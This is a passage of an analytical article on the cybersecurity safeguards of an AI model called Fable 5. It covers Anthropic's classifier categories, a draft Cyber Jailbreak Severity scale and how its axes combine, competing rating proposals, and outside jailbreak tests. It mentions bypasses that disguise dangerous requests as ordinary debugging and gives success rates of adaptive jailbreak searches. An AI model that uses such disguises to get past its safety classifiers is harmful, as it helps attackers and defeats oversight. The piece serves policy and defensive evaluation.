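A margin therefore works well against small bypasses, but not against a disguise that makes a dangerous request look like ordinary debugging, because no usable cut-off would catch the request.

A few days after announcing the return of Fable 5, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers are supposed to block.

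| Category | Examples | Intended response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other public models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
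| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Finding the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report fits the low-risk category if Anthropic is right that other models could find them. But Anthropic's list puts exploit development in the high-risk category, so at least one result, the exploit demonstration, seems to have gone beyond the margin, even though Anthropic described the whole episode as routine defensive work. The company can still argue that the demonstration was harmless because much weaker models could write it, but that argument is about what the attacker gained and doesn't depend on the safety margin.

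### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The same publication contains an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which grades what attackers gain from a jailbreak. Anthropic developed the scale with its Glasswing partners, after complaining that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A finding's level depends on its scores on four axes.

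| Axis | What gets a low score | What gets a high score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
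| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores to get an initial level. The assessor may raise that level but not lower it. A higher level may be justified, for example, if the model has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software or if no quick repair is possible. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and a basic SQL injection example of the kind found in tutorials is CJS-0.

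Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have been severe. A jailbreak that got a present-day model to find the same flaw would be CJS-0, because every scanner now detects it.

An attack success rate does not capture this distinction. A technique that works 90% of the time is still low in severity if it reveals only what a free scanner would find, while one that works once in 1,000 attempts could do enormous damage if it reveals an unknown flaw in banking software. The scale counts the success rate only as part of ease of weaponisation, where a technique that needs many retries scores lower.

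The scale has the opposite gap, because it grades jailbreaks that someone has already found and gives no estimate of how many remain. Two models could each have one known CJS-2 jailbreak even if one model's safeguards took an hour to break and the other's took a month. The discoverability score reflects some of that difference until someone publishes the technique, which raises the score to the maximum. Anyone deciding whether to release a model still needs tests of how hard the next jailbreak is to find.

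### Where the scale needs judgment

The scale would not have settled the dispute over Fable 5, because an assessor would first have to decide how much capability the bypass unlocked, which was the point in dispute. By Anthropic's account, the capability gain was zero and the bypass was CJS-0. If the bypass opened up the full abilities of Mythos, as the government's side maintained, it would score near the top for capability gain and high for breadth. Anthropic was also a party to the dispute when it proposed a rule under which its own account of the incident gets the lowest possible rating. The rule is reasonable, but Anthropic's stake in the dispute is a good argument for having someone other than the developer assign the scores.

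With a moving baseline, jailbreak ratings can also fall as the world becomes more dangerous. If another company released a model with equal hacking abilities and no safeguards, every jailbreak of Fable 5 that offered the same help would fall to CJS-0. OpenAI avoids a similar drift in its capability thresholds by comparing its models with the tools of 2021. But a fixed baseline for jailbreaks would keep treating the discovery of Log4Shell as a serious gain years after every defender had a scanner for it. A government might want to use the moving baseline to decide how urgently to fix a particular jailbreak, and the fixed one to track how much help attackers can get overall.

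Adding the four scores makes sense if each axis is roughly logarithmic. Each extra point then means several times more harm or several times more attackers, so adding points amounts to multiplying those quantities. But the same total can describe very different jailbreaks. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4. A secret jailbreak that gives expert-level help with every kind of attack, but takes great skill to use, might score 4 + 4 + 0 + 0. One that helps slightly with a few tasks and is fairly easy to find and use might score 1 + 1 + 3 + 3. Both total 8, but if the first one leaks, its score for how easy it is to find quickly rises from 0 to 4, which brings its total to 12.

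Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's draft proposal with the systems that security teams use for ordinary software flaws. Those teams use CVSS to score how severe a flaw is, EPSS to estimate how likely attackers are to exploit it soon, and SSVC to help decide what to do. Anthropic's draft instead combines severity and likelihood in one number. Publishing the four scores next to the total would keep severity and likelihood separate.

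CNAS proposes a different set of four axes. Three are close to Anthropic's: how many requests the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the answers are, and how many people can obtain or reproduce it. The fourth is depth, which is whether the jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or an agent carrying out a long task. Depth would have been useful in June because it describes the British team's progress from single answers to several steps of agent action. That progress would affect the level on Anthropic's scale only indirectly.

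Neither proposal specifies a level at which a government should force a company to withdraw a model. Anthropic promises to start work on emergency measures immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. For less serious jailbreaks, it says only that it will use the scale to guide its response.

### Adoption and later tests

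By November 2026, the industry had moved toward a common scale. Ferreira reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, has proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. It grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. A shared system would make it harder for each company to choose the measure that suits it, but the Forum's members would still write the rules for judging their own products.

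Fable 5 has done fairly well in outside tests. It resisted all the attacks in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, and Franco's adaptive search succeeded on about 5% of harmful requests. Neither test was designed to check Amazon's technique, so Anthropic's own statement is still the only support for the claim of over 99%.

Anthropic has also invited security researchers to report hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 through the bug-reporting platform HackerOne. Gleave points out that this programme is unpaid but lets researchers disclose what they find, whereas Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks is much more restrictive. He attributes the difference to outside pressure after the June order, not to the size of the risks. An unpaid programme may attract fewer skilled attackers than a paid one, so a small number of reports would be weak evidence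 that few jailbreaks exist.
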